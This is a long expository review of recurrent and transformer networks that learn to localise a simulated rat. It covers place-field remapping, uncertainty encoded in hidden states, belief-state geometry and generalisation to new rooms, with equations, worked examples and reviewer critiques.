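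The same reviewer pointed out that the study examined only global remapping, and thought that finding it in different rooms was not very surprising. This is a gap in the comparison, and the simulated rat's senses make it hard to close. In rats, Leutgeb and colleagues obtained rate remapping by changing the colour or shape of a box that stayed in the same place. The simulated rat has no sense of colour, but moving one corner of a familiar room by a few centimetres could be a substitute. Increasing the shift step by step would show whether the map changes gradually or all at once.

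Place fields in artificial networks can also change within a single environment. *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes a different LSTM, trained first to predict its inputs in a maze and then to collect rewards there. The fields of 50 out of 380 units drifted towards the reward sites. Training was still changing the network's weights during this drift, so it differs from the remapping in Kanitscheider and Fiete's networks, whose weights were fixed.

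The weak tuning to heading is the least impressive of the similarities. The first reviewer objected that units that ignore heading are to be expected, because the network's target is a position, which does not depend on heading. The target constrains only the output, so hidden units could still depend on heading. One could have the activity $x + \cos\theta$ and another $x - \cos\theta$, where $x$ is the eastward position and $\theta$ the heading, and their average would be exactly $x$. But there is little reason for training to produce this. Once the network has used the heading to update its position, it no longer needs the heading, and the output weights must cancel any trace of it left in the hidden units. The finding would have been more informative if the network had also had to report its heading, or if the units had developed the direction-dependent fields that real place cells often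 have on narrow tracks. Kanitscheider and Fiete list such directionality among the features that a more biological network might show.

### The multichart model

Before researchers trained networks to navigate, the leading explanation of remapping was the multichart model, the hand-designed network by Samsonovich and McNaughton. A chart is an arrangement of all the neurons on an imaginary floor, with each neuron at the centre of its place field. Every room has its own chart, and the designer draws the neurons' positions at random for each one. Battaglia and Treves (1998), in *Attractor neural networks storing multiple space representations*, analyse a network of this type, in which the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$ is

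$$J_{ij} = \frac{|M|}{N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{p} K\big(|r_i^{(\mu)} - r_j^{(\mu)}|\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons, $|M|$ the area of the floor, $p$ the number of charts and $r_i^{(\mu)}$ the field centre of neuron $i$ in chart $\mu$. The function $K$ is large for short distances and small for long ones.

Neurons with neighbouring fields in room A therefore excite each other and can sustain a local bump of activity that represents the rat's position. Two such neurons may be far apart on the chart for room B. Global remapping is thus built into this model, whereas the LSTM develops it during training.

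All the charts share one set of connections. While the bump is moving on the chart for room A, the terms for the other rooms act as noise, and with too many charts the noise destroys the bump. This limits how many rooms the model can handle, which is why Kanitscheider and Fiete estimate that it would need 175,000 neurons for the 100 rooms that their 256 LSTM units can handle.

That estimate depends on the model, because Battaglia and Treves found that capacity varies with the share of neurons active at once and the density of the connections. In one fully connected version, where each field covered about a quarter of a two-dimensional floor, capacity was about 0.0008 charts per neuron, a fifth of the value used in the estimate. At that rate, the map layer alone would need 125,000 neurons for 100 rooms.

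The third NIPS reviewer objected that an LSTM unit can compute more than a neuron in the model can, and later theoretical work supports this. *On the supra-linear storage in dense networks of grid and place cells* (2025) attributes the low capacity of multichart networks to their pairwise connections, in which each neuron adds up separate contributions from the others. An LSTM's gates multiply signals, so one unit's effect on another can depend on the activity of many others. Part of the LSTM's advantage may therefore come from how much each unit can compute rather than from training.

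The LSTM's advantage in size is even larger when measured in connections. It has about 262,000 recurrent weights, while the map layer in the original estimate, with 25,000 fully connected neurons, would have 625 million. But a formula sets those connections directly and can add a room in one step, whereas the LSTM learned its 100 rooms over 250,000 training trials. The multichart model must also be able to hold a bump in place on every chart, which is a stricter requirement than reporting position accurately during a walk. The comparison shows that a small trained network can distinguish 100 rooms, but it is weak evidence about how many neurons the hippocampus needs to do so.

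### Place-like outputs and boundary-tuned recurrent units

Place-like units need not appear in the recurrent layer. Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, trained a simple recurrent network with 500 units, which feed into 100 output units. Activity in both layers is never negative, and training penalises activity in the recurrent layer. The network receives the rat's velocity and a label that identifies one of six rooms, including a square, a circle and a square with a dividing wall. It receives no touch input and isn't given the rat's starting position. The only information about absolute position comes from the rat's movements, which rule out some starting points because the rat can't walk through walls.

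The important difference from the LSTM is the way the network reports its position. Its output units are not coordinates. A fixed formula with no trainable weights converts their activities into a position in two steps. It first gives each output unit $i$ a centre $\mu_i$, the average of the rat's true positions $x_t$ along the walk, weighted by the unit's activity $p_i(t)$. It then estimates the position at each moment as the average of the centres, weighted by the units' current activities:

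$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_t p_i(t)\,x_t}{\sum_t p_i(t)}, \qquad \hat{x}_t = \frac{\sum_i p_i(t)\,\mu_i}{\sum_i p_i(t)}$$

Suppose one unit has its centre at 20 cm on a 100 cm track and another has its centre at 80 cm. If their current activities are 3 and 1, the estimated position is $(3 \times 20 + 1 \times 80)/4 = 35$ cm.

This formula favours compact fields. A unit that is equally active along the whole track has its centre at 50 cm and pulls every estimate towards the middle. So does a unit with one field at each end, because its centre lies halfway between them, where it is never active. Training lowers the error by giving each output unit a single field or silencing it. Pettersen and colleagues say that place cells inspired the decoder, and acknowledge that extracting one centre per unit may explain why their units lack the multiple fields that real place cells have in large spaces. The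 decoder also encouraged the roundness of these fields, which the third reviewer had found lacking in the LSTM's.

After training, the most active output units have single, round fields that fade smoothly from the centre, though some fields near walls and corners are irregular. About half of the output units are silent in the square room. In the recurrent layer, most units are silent, and the most active ones respond along the walls, like border cells. When Pettersen and colleagues trained another network in a tilted square, these responses followed the tilted walls, so the coordinate system of the velocity input does not fully explain them.

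To test for remapping, Pettersen and colleagues moved the simulated rat from the square to the square with a dividing wall and back again, with the weights fixed. They correlated each unit's maps, tried rotations of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and kept the highest value, so that a map that had merely rotated would not count as a new one. They also compared overall activity levels, which correlation ignores. The changes differ between the layers:

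| Change | Output units | Recurrent units |
|---|---|---|
| Different room and label | Fields move to unrelated places, and many units are active in only one room | Fields stay along the same walls, but activity changes strongly and many units fall silent |
| Return to the first room | Fields return | Activity returns |
| Familiar square stretched, same label | Fields stretch, and some split in two | Fields extend along the walls |

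The output units thus remap globally, while the recurrent units mainly show rate remapping, often in the extreme form of switching on or off. This rate remapping can produce the global remapping. Most of the weights from the room labels to the recurrent units are negative, and the weights for different rooms are largely uncorrelated, so each label suppresses a different set of boundary-tuned units. As a much simplified example, suppose an output unit receives input from one recurrent unit active along the west wall and another active along the east wall. If the label for room A suppresses the eastern unit and the label for room B suppresses the western one, the output unit's field is in the west in room A and in the east in room B, although neither recurrent unit has changed its preferred location.

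The label almost entirely determines which map the network uses. When Pettersen and colleagues gave the network the square room's label in all six rooms, its maps all matched those for the square, apart from some stretching. The LSTM receives no label, so its remapping depends on what it has inferred about the room from wall contacts. That makes it a better model of how an animal recognises a place, while the 2025 network shows more clearly how a known change of context could move place fields.

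The decoder also lets output units remap freely. It recomputes the centres from the true positions on every walk, so a unit can have its field anywhere in a new room without causing an error. The LSTM's output weights are the same in all rooms and don't allow this. When an eLife reviewer asked about the decoder's freedom, Pettersen and colleagues replied that the network could in principle form a new set of fields for every walk, but in practice uses a fixed arrangement in each room. According to the reviews, it is also unclear whether the results generalise beyond this set-up.

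The field centres tend to form a roughly hexagonal pattern in open rooms, although no unit in the network resembles a grid cell. In recordings from mice, Pettersen and colleagues found that place field centres cluster more than expected by chance, but most mice showed no clear hexagonal pattern.

Recording only from this network's recurrent layer would reveal border cells but no place cells. In Kanitscheider and Fiete's network, the recurrent layer contains the place fields, and the activity of the two output units rises and falls with the coordinates. The networks differ in too many ways to say which feature is responsible, but a search for place-like units clearly has to include more than one layer. Boundary units also don't always come in an earlier layer than place units. In *Learning Place Cell Representations and Context-Dependent Remapping*, Pettersen, Rogge and Lepperød (2024) trained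 networks to produce similar activity patterns for nearby positions and dissimilar ones for distant positions. In their recurrent network, the recurrent units themselves became place-like or active in parallel bands across the floor.

The training target depends on the distances between activity patterns and on their overall size, but not on which unit does what. Randomly shuffling the maps among all the units of a trained network leaves every distance the same, so the new code meets the target as well as the old one. But the correlation between each unit's old and new maps drops to around zero, as in global remapping. Comparing two rooms unit by unit can therefore suggest two unrelated maps even when the population has kept the same spatial structure. Detecting that structure requires comparing the distances between whole activity patterns in each room.

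## How the hidden state represents uncertainty

The LSTM outputs a single position estimate at every step, but it could hardly be as accurate as the particle filter if it stored only that estimate. Kanitscheider and Fiete therefore searched the hidden units for information about how uncertain the estimate was.

### Why one best guess is not enough

Suppose a rat is equally likely to be 1 m north or 1 m south of the centre of a room. The mean of the two positions is the centre, even though the rat is not there. The north–south variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is $\tfrac12(1)^2+\tfrac12(-1)^2 = 1$ square metre. If the two possible positions were each 10 cm from the centre, the mean would be the same, but the variance would be 0.01 square metres.

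An agent needs the variance to decide how far to trust new evidence. Say it has an estimate with variance $C$ and gets a measurement whose error has variance $R$. The best linear correction moves the estimate a fraction

$$K = \frac{C}{C+R}$$

of the way towards the measurement. If the measurement is typically off by 10 cm, $R$ is 0.01, so $K$ is 0.99 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. An agent that remembered only the mean could not tell the two cases apart.

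In two dimensions, the spread has three terms. $C_{xx}$ is the east–west variance, $C_{yy}$ is the north–south variance, and $C_{xy}$ is the average product of the eastward and northward deviations from the mean. In the example, $C_{yy}$ is 1 and the other two are zero. If the rat were instead either 1 m north and 1 m east of the centre, or 1 m south and 1 m west, $C_{xy}$ would also be 1, and evidence that the rat was in the north would show that it was also in the east.

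### Decoding the covariances

Kanitscheider and Fiete reasoned that if the network tracks probabilities, its hidden units should predict how uncertain the position is. They fitted a linear regression from the hidden units of the localisation-only network to the three covariance terms of the particle filter's position estimate. The regression predicted all three terms on held-out data, which they show in a plot.

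Training never compared the network's activity with a covariance. The regression therefore finds information in the hidden units that the network does not report.

A network could contain some of this information without tracking probabilities. The uncertainty shrinks as the rat touches more walls, so a unit that only counted contacts would predict part of the variance. The estimated position also partly predicts $C_{xy}$. The filter's particles often form an arc around the room. In the north-east the arc runs from north-west to south-east, which makes $C_{xy}$ negative, while in the north-west $C_{xy}$ is positive. A good control would be to predict the covariances from the estimated position and the number of contacts alone, then measure how much the hidden units add.

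Means and covariances also do not fix the shape of a distribution. Three different distributions along the north–south line all have a mean at the centre and a variance of 1 square metre. If the rat then discovers that it is in the northern half of the room, the best estimate depends on which distribution was correct:

| Distribution before the discovery | Best estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Two points, 1 m north and 1 m south | 1.00 m north |
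| Bell curve | 0.80 m north |
| Even spread from 1.73 m south to 1.73 m north | 0.87 m north |

The particle filter keeps the whole shape of the distribution over positions, and the LSTM matches its accuracy in a room where that distribution often has several peaks. This suggests that the hidden state contains more than a mean and a covariance. But the controls did not include a method that keeps only a mean and a covariance. The single-hypothesis filter, which did much worse, keeps only a position, so it is still unclear how much of the shape the network needs.

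The LSTM's dynamics are deterministic, so the same inputs always lead to the same hidden state. The network therefore does not store the distribution as a set of random guesses, as a particle filter does, or sample from it over time, as some theories say the brain does. Whatever uncertainty it keeps must be encoded in its pattern of activity.

### Several rooms, then one

In the specialised network, the room outputs show the uncertainty directly. Early in a trial, several of the 100 outputs have substantial activations. As the rat touches more walls, the candidate rooms narrow to one. Kanitscheider and Fiete suggest reading the activations as a probability distribution over rooms.

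The cross-entropy loss encourages the network to spread probability across rooms when the evidence is ambiguous. If the evidence fits two rooms equally well, giving each a probability of 0.5 produces a loss of 0.69 whichever is correct. Giving one 0.99 and the other 0.01 produces a loss of 0.01 half the time and 4.61 the other half, an average of 2.31. Spreading probability across rooms is therefore less surprising than the hidden units' ability to predict covariances. Showing that the activations are accurate probabilities would also require checking that rooms with an activation of 0.3 are correct about 30% of the time.

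### Two positions held at once

A later experiment shows more clearly how a recurrent network can keep two possible positions and use them. In *Spatial reasoning via recurrent neural dynamics in mouse retrosplenial cortex*, Voigts, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2025) trained a simple recurrent network with 128 hidden units to locate an animal on a circular track. The animal starts at an unknown point and passes two to four identical landmarks. The network receives noisy velocity and, at each landmark, a map of all the landmarks, but it is not told which one the animal has reached.

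If landmark A is at 0 degrees, landmark B is at 120 degrees, and the animal moves in the direction from A to B, the first landmark it meets could be either one. If it meets another after 120 degrees, it must have started from A and reached B. If it meets nothing there, it must have started from B, and the next landmark will be A, after 240 degrees. The second landmark looks the same in both cases, so the network has to use its memory to identify it.

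Each output unit had a preferred position on the track. After the first landmark, the units' activity formed two peaks, which moved along with the animal. After the second, one peak remained. The network was as accurate as a nearly optimal particle filter and more accurate than a method that corrected a single estimate at each landmark. When Voigts and colleagues included the landmark's identity in the network's input, the two-peak states did not develop.

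The output can have two peaks because the training target was a bump of activity at the true position. Training with squared error pushes the output towards the average of the possible targets, so two equally likely positions give two bumps of half the height, whereas the LSTM's coordinate outputs give the midpoint.

Just before the second landmark, the hidden units' activity depended on how far the animal had travelled since the first. The same landmark input then moved the activity to different states, each corresponding to the correct position. The filter's variance could also be decoded from the network, but the different responses to identical input are better evidence that the remembered information affects the computation.

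Voigts and colleagues also recorded from the retrosplenial cortex, a brain area involved in navigation, in four mice doing a similar task. Activity in the five seconds before the second landmark became visible predicted whether the mouse would choose the correct reward port.

### The dimension of the activity

The 256 activities of the LSTM's hidden units define a point in a space with 256 dimensions. As the rat moves, the point moves too, but it may visit only a small part of that space. Kanitscheider and Fiete estimated the dimension of the region it visits:

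| Network | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|
| One familiar room | 5.5 |
| 100 familiar rooms | 5.6 |
| New rooms | 8.5 |

They call this quantity the "fractal manifold dimension", and the first NIPS reviewer asked what that was. A common way to estimate such a dimension is to choose a recorded state, draw a ball of radius $R$ around it, and count the other states inside. If the states lie along a line, doubling the radius doubles the count. On a flat sheet the count grows fourfold, and in a solid volume eightfold. In general,

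$$N(R) \propto R^{D},$$

so the dimension $D$ is the slope of $\log N$ plotted against $\log R$. It need not be a whole number. With $D = 5.5$, doubling the radius multiplies the count by about 45.

Voigts and colleagues applied this method to their own network. They reduced the activity to its 20 directions of greatest variance, averaged the counts around 1,000 randomly chosen states, and obtained a dimension of about 3.

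If the hidden states are low-dimensional, a few numbers are enough to specify the network's state, even when many units are active. A population of place-like units can trace out a two-dimensional surface in a space with hundreds of dimensions, much as a crumpled sheet of paper is still two-dimensional. Kanitscheider and Fiete conclude that their networks keep only the "summary statistics" that matter for the task.

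A summary statistic compresses a history into a few numbers. For example, predicting the next toss of a coin with an unknown bias requires only the number of heads and the number of tosses so far, because the order of the tosses does not matter. The two coordinates of a position estimate and their three covariance terms would make five numbers, close to the measured dimension of 5.5. But this match does not establish what the dimensions represent, because the hidden units also receive speed and heading, which could account for some of them. The third NIPS reviewer noted only that the dimension was low but higher than that of physical space.

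Kanitscheider and Fiete were surprised that the dimension was nearly the same for one room and 100 rooms, but the way they measured it makes this result likely. A stack of 100 well-separated sheets is still two-dimensional, because a small ball around any point contains only one sheet. Similarly, if each familiar room has its own region of activity, adding rooms adds regions without raising the dimension. New rooms vary continuously in shape, so a network that learns about them during a trial needs additional continuous variables, which could explain the higher value of 8.5.

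The value of 8.5 is also harder to measure. Over a tenfold range of radius, the count would have to grow by a factor of about 300 million, far more than the number of states in a realistic sample, so the slope has to come from a narrower range. It would help to know the dimension of the particle filter's distributions too. If the distributions that arise in this task vary in only five or six ways, even a network that represented them completely would have a low dimension.

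Kanitscheider and Fiete offered their estimates as a prediction for the hippocampus. Voigts and colleagues later found a dimension of about 5.4 in the retrosplenial cortex of mice. This supports the prediction only weakly, because the brain area and the task were different, and the network Voigts and colleagues used solved a simplified version of their task with a dimension of about 3.

### Belief states in sequence models

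Other researchers have looked for probability distributions in networks trained to predict the next symbol, or token, in a sequence. They call the ideal summary of the past a belief state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines it as any function $b_t$ of the past tokens $X_{1:t}$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid b_t] = \mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid X_{1:t}]$$

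for every (bounded) function $f$ of the future tokens. In other words, someone who knows $b_t$ can predict the future as well as someone who knows the whole past.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generated sequences from a process called Mess3. It has three hidden states and produces one of three tokens, A, B or C, at each step. An observer who knows the rules but cannot see the state can only assign it probabilities $\eta$. After token $x$, these become

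$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of moving between states while producing $x$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Like a particle filter, the rule combines a movement step with a weighting step. With one common choice of parameters, an observer who starts with equal probabilities has (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) after an A, and about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05) if a B follows.

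Every possible belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. For Mess3, the beliefs that arise form an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer, a type of network that processes the tokens of a sequence in parallel, to predict the next token. They then used linear regression to map its 64 internal activities to the beliefs, and the mapped points formed the same fractal. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the points collapsed to the middle of the triangle.

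A second process tested whether the network keeps more information than it needs for its next output. The process produces two random bits and then a third that depends on both. The first bit does not help predict the second, but the network must remember the first to predict the third. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between beliefs well ($R^2 = 0.95$) and distances between next-token predictions poorly (0.31). Similarly, the LSTM's uncertainty does not appear in its current position output, but it matters at the next wall.

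Recurrent networks develop the same geometry. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained a transformer, an LSTM and two other recurrent networks on four processes, including Mess3. Each network had four layers of 64 units and read sequences of eight tokens. A linear map from the activities to the beliefs fitted well in trained networks and poorly in untrained ones. For the transformer and the LSTM, the similarities between pairs of decoded beliefs matched the correct values on three processes, with an $R^2$ between 0.99 and 1.00.

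One of these processes has no exact model with finitely many hidden states, but two numbers are enough to summarise any past sequence. The activity of both networks matched this two-number summary much better than it matched the beliefs of an approximate model with 64 states.

These processes are much simpler than navigation. Predicting every future token also requires a complete belief, whereas a network trained to act may need less. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts and Bolland (2022) studied recurrent networks that learned to estimate the future reward of each action. During training, the hidden states came to carry more information about beliefs relevant to choosing actions and less about irrelevant ones.

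In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the Mess3 transformer uses its decoded beliefs by changing its activity along the directions a decoder had found. Ordinary regression decoded the beliefs almost perfectly, but changing activity along its directions had virtually no effect on the output. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, decoded less accurately but found directions that changed the predictions mostly as the theory requires. The transformer therefore does use its beliefs, but not along the directions that the more accurate decoder found. Testing on held-out sequences did not expose this problem, so the cross-validation in Kanitscheider and Fiete's regression cannot rule it out for the covariances.

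## Localising in environments never seen in training

In a familiar room, the LSTM's weights can store where the walls are, and the hidden state only has to track where the rat might be. In the generalised task, every trial uses a new random room, so the weights cannot contain its layout. The hidden state and memory cells must hold everything the network learns about the walls, and they start with no information about the room.

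### Accuracy in new rooms

In the new rooms, the network's position error was about 50% higher than that of a particle filter given the exact shape of each room from the start. Kanitscheider and Fiete call this filter "oracular" because no agent entering a new room could have that information. Part of the gap is therefore unavoidable, and the rest comes from the network's own inefficiency. Separating the two would require comparing the network with a good filter that also had to infer each room's shape. Without that comparison, it is unclear how close the network comes to the best possible performance.

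The network did far better than path integration. The task is to report position relative to the starting point, so path integration begins with no error and fails only because of drift. The network must therefore be using something other than movement signals to limit drift.

It could do this without mapping anything. The corners are on average 33 cm from the centre of the room, so a rat is seldom 90 cm from where it started. If path integration puts the rat that far away, the estimate is almost certainly wrong, and moving the estimate back towards the usual range will reduce the error. A network could learn this correction from 300,000 training rooms.

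Kanitscheider and Fiete tested this possibility with a "naive Bayes" filter, which combines path integration with the distribution of the rat's locations across all the rooms. As a simplified example, suppose that eastward positions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 15 cm, and that path integration is typically off by 15 cm. The best estimate is then halfway between zero and the path-integration reading, so a reading of 40 cm becomes 20 cm. As path integration gets worse, the estimate approaches zero wherever the rat is. The network did far better than this filter, so it must use information about the particular room.

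### Telling new rooms apart

Kanitscheider and Fiete then looked for this information in the hidden units. They froze the input and recurrent weights of the generalised network, ran it in the 100 rooms of the specialised task, and trained only a new output layer to name the room. The layer gives each room $r$ a score

$$s_r = w_r \cdot h_t + b_r$$

and chooses the room with the highest score. Only the weights $w_r$ and offsets $b_r$ changed during this training. Late in a trial, the classifier was right nearly 85% of the time, compared with 1% by guessing. The specialised network, whose recurrent weights had also trained on these rooms, came close to 100%.

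The recurrent layer was not trained in these rooms, but the classifier was trained on labelled walks in them. The experiment therefore shows that the hidden state differs reliably between rooms. An LSTM with random weights would be a useful control, because its hidden state would also mix past inputs, and a classifier might identify some of the rooms from that mixture.

Kanitscheider and Fiete interpret the separation of rooms as "a simple form of spontaneous map-building". The first NIPS reviewer questioned this, asking whether extracting some features that identify each room would be enough. For example, the average time between wall contacts is longer in a wide room than in a narrow one. Several such features together could identify a room without specifying where any wall is.

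The objection applies to the classifier result, but less to the accuracy in new rooms. In a familiar room, the network only needs features that identify the room, because its weights can supply the matching layout. In a new room it has no stored layout, so it needs some information about where the walls are to correct its position estimate. That information could still be crude, such as how far the room extends in a few directions.

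The dimension of the generalised network's hidden activity suggests that it may keep less than the full outline of a room. The outline depends on at least ten numbers, the distances of the room's corners from its centre, and the rat's position adds two more. A network that kept all of these would need about 12 dimensions, but the estimate was 8.5, although estimates this high tend to be too low when data are limited. The dimension was the same within a single room, where the true outline is constant, so any dimensions that describe the outline would have to reflect the network's changing estimate of it. Decoding the position of each wall from the hidden state, before and after the rat first touches it, would be a more direct test.

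The place fields also suggest that the network learns something specific about each new room. In each room, they are the same on two different walks, even though the network has to rebuild its representation from scratch on every trial. The network trained in a single room lacks stable fields and stable remapping in other rooms, though Kanitscheider and Fiete mention this without showing the data. This is probably because its weights encode one set of walls, so contact with different walls leads it to make the wrong corrections.

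### How activity can hold a map

An LSTM can store a new map without changing its weights because its memory cells can hold a value for many steps. Suppose one memory cell tracks the rat's northward position and another is reserved for the position of the north wall:

1. The rat first touches the north wall when its estimated position is 28 cm north and the wall is 2 cm ahead. The input gate of the second cell opens, and the cell stores 30 cm.
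2. The input gate closes and the forget gate stays at 1, so the cell keeps this value while the rat explores.
3. The rat touches the same wall again, now 3 cm ahead, but the position estimate has drifted to 41 cm. The network subtracts 3 from the stored 30 and corrects the estimate to 27 cm.

In another room, the network would use the same weights, which contain the procedure, but store a different number in its memory cells, which contain the map. A real solution must also work out which wall the rat has touched and allow for errors in the stored value. The trained network may do all this quite differently. It has enough memory for the map, since ten corners have 20 coordinates and the network carries 512 numbers from one step to the next.

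Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning, or learning to learn. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, distinguish an outer loop, in which training changes the weights over many tasks, from an inner loop, in which the trained network learns about one task through its activity alone. They trained a transformer on five-by-five grids, each with a hidden reward. The squares in every new grid were marked by unfamiliar sensory patterns. The transformer received a record of an exploratory walk and had to choose moves towards the reward.

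With its weights fixed, the transformer performed almost as well as possible after a single encounter with the reward. When the record contained only a roundabout route, it took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves, and often went through squares missing from the record. However, all the grids had the same layout, which the weights could store, so the transformer only had to learn which pattern belonged to which square. It could also use the whole record at any time, whereas the LSTM has to compress its past into a state of fixed size.

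The recurrent network of Voigts and colleagues is closer to the LSTM in this respect. Its activity represented two possible positions until a second landmark ruled one out. The correlations between pairs of units were largely the same before and after that landmark, which suggests that the same fixed dynamics produced the activity in both stages. But the network received the landmark map as an input, so it had to store only its possible positions.

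Besides a procedure, training supplies a prior, a set of expectations about what rooms are like. Bayes' rule combines it with the evidence from a trial:

$$p(\text{room} \mid \text{contacts}) \propto p(\text{contacts} \mid \text{room})\; p(\text{room})$$

Suppose the north wall is on average 30 cm from the starting point, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the rat measures it at 44 cm, with a typical error of 10 cm. The best estimate is 32.8 cm, only a fraction $25/(25+100) = 0.2$ of the way from the average to the measurement. Because the rat touches the walls so rarely, Kanitscheider and Fiete conclude that the network must have learned strong priors of this kind from "statistically similar environments".

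A strong prior makes estimates worse when the environment differs from those it was learned from. If the wall is 60 cm away and the rat measures this correctly, the same calculation gives 36 cm, an error of 24 cm.

### The objection that the rooms were too similar

The test rooms were new but came from the same random process as the training rooms, so the first NIPS reviewer wanted a test in totally different environments. The second reviewer described the rooms as "different, but not very different" and asked whether the network could cope with large differences in size. After reading the rebuttal, the third reviewer agreed with the first that testing only in similar rooms was an important limitation.

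Kanitscheider and Fiete, on the other hand, write of "environments with very different shapes". Both descriptions are defensible, depending on how finely rooms are distinguished. Roughly, if only three distances per corner make a noticeable difference, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ kinds of room, and 300,000 training rooms would include each kind about five times. With four distances, there are more than a million kinds, and most would be missing from training. In either case, the network must identify the kind of room it is in without a label. The results show that it learns about individual rooms within a trial, but not whether its procedure works outside the training range.

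Three changes to the rooms would test this in different ways:

- **Size.** In a room twice as large, the rat touches walls less often and drifts further between contacts. The network also has to report coordinates that it never reported in training. Each unit's activity lies between −1 and 1, so the output, a weighted sum, has a fixed maximum. A failure could therefore come from the output range and not from the mapping. Rooms of half the size avoid this problem, because all their coordinates are familiar and only the network's expectations about size are wrong.
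- **Shape.** The training rooms have straight walls arranged around a centre. In a U-shaped room, a line from one point can leave the room and enter it again, so success there would suggest that the network records where it has met walls instead of adjusting a typical outline.
- **Obstacles.** In training, every contact happened at the edge of the room. If the rat bumps into a pillar in the middle, a network that relies on this regularity will move its estimate to the edge. A network that stores the positions of contacts could treat the pillar as another landmark.

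Networks may localise poorly in rooms larger than those they were trained in. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) considers networks that process strings of symbols, and defines a coordinate as any quantity, such as a position or a count, that takes new values as the input grows. It proves that if a learner's answers depend on a coordinate, another learner can behave identically on all inputs up to the training size and differently on some larger one, so the training data cannot determine what happens beyond that size. In the paper's example, a transformer that reversed strings of 40 symbols without error was at chance by length 50. A position in a larger room is also a coordinate, although the proof does not imply that any particular network must fail.

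No later study appears to have run these tests on Kanitscheider and Fiete's LSTM. The most relevant later work uses networks with a different design, which represent the rules of space separately from the contents of a particular environment.

### The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine

In *Generalisation of structural knowledge in the hippocampal-entorhinal system*, Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2018) argued that a network can reuse its knowledge of space more easily if it represents places separately from what is found there. Their model became known as the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine, or TEM, after Edward Tolman and the memory researcher Howard Eichenbaum.

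An agent walks on a grid in which every location has a randomly chosen object. At each step the model receives the move and the object, and has to predict the next object. Suppose the agent starts at a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig. If it now goes west, it will be back at the cat. It has never gone west from the pig, so the model cannot predict the cat from a memory of past transitions. It must have learned that moves north, east, south and west cancel out, which is true on every such grid.

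The full version, which Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, describe, has two main parts. The first keeps track of location. Its activity $g_t$ changes with each move $a$ according to

$$g_{t+1} = \sigma(g_t W_a)$$

where $W_a$ is a learned set of weights for that move and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Training adjusts these weights over many environments, so that different locations have different codes and a closed loop leads back to the same code.

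The second part is a memory of which object is at which location. The model multiplies every element of the location code $g$ by every element of the object code $x$ to get a combined code $p$. It then strengthens the connections $M$ between units of $p$ that are active together, a rule known as Hebbian learning. These connections let the model retrieve the object stored with a given location code.

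In the example, the model stores the cat with the starting location code. The four moves bring the code back to its starting value, and the model retrieves the cat from memory. The model has inferred a transition it never encountered, using a rule learned in earlier environments and a single memory from this one.

TEM's accuracy in a new environment depends on the share of locations it has visited, not the share of links it has travelled. In one example grid, 18 steps are enough to infer all 42 links, at least 24 of which the agent has never used. The 2018 version was less polished, but its predictions for untravelled links were still considerably more accurate than the 2% expected by chance. The method also works outside physical space. After learning from other family trees how relationships combine, TEM can infer relationships between people who weren't in those trees. Given that Bob is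 Cat's brother and Cat is Fran's mother, it infers that Fran is Bob's niece.

TEM changes connections in each new environment, while the LSTM changes only its activity. But these connections, $M$, are reset in each environment and change by a fixed rule, so they act like a very large version of the LSTM's hidden state. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, showed that retrieval from $M$ closely resembles attention in a transformer. The transformer compares the current location code with all earlier ones and returns the objects from the best matches, so it can make the same kind of inference without changing any connections.

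A more important difference is that Whittington and colleagues built the separation into TEM. Its success shows that the separation is enough for such inferences, but not that the LSTM learned something similar. In the LSTM's task, the shared structure would be the way movements add up, and the content would be the layout of the walls. The LSTM's task is also harder, because it involves drift and walls that all feel alike, whereas Whittington and colleagues used a version of TEM without noise in its movements or senses.

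TEM offers a new way to look at remapping. The place fields of its combined units change position between environments, while its location units, many of which resemble grid cells, keep their relationships to one another. The model predicts that a place cell will tend to move to a spot where the same grid cells are active as before. In recordings from rats, grid cell activity at the peaks of place fields correlated across two environments ($r = 0.32$, 115 pairs of cells). The correlation was 0.27 in mice (64 pairs) and 0.31 in the model. These correlations are modest, but they suggest that apparently random remapping can preserve some structure.

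TEM's location codes also worked in square grids of different sizes, but this does not answer the reviewers' question because the grids were 8 to 11 locations wide, the same range as in training.

In *MapFormers*, Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) studied transformers that learn how each move changes a location code. They trained the models on grids 64 locations wide and tested them on grids 32 and 128 wide, scoring only predictions for places the agent had already visited. The versions designed for two dimensions were right 99 to 100% of the time in all conditions. A standard four-layer transformer scored 82% at the training size and 68% on the largest grids.

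This is good evidence that a built-in method of path integration helps a network generalise, but it is a weak test of room size. The largest grids also had longer walks and more empty locations, so the effect of size alone is unknown. If the moves were random, a walk of 128 steps would typically end only about 11 locations from its start, and the agent would seldom cover the grid's full width. Rambaud and colleagues compared only transformers, so the results do not show how an LSTM or TEM would have done.

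In *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay*, Bakermans, Warren and colleagues (2025) trained a network to choose the best move towards a reward in rooms with randomly placed walls. Given only the agent's location, the network did well in the training room but failed once the walls or the reward moved. Given the distance and direction of each wall and reward instead, it immediately chose good moves in new layouts.

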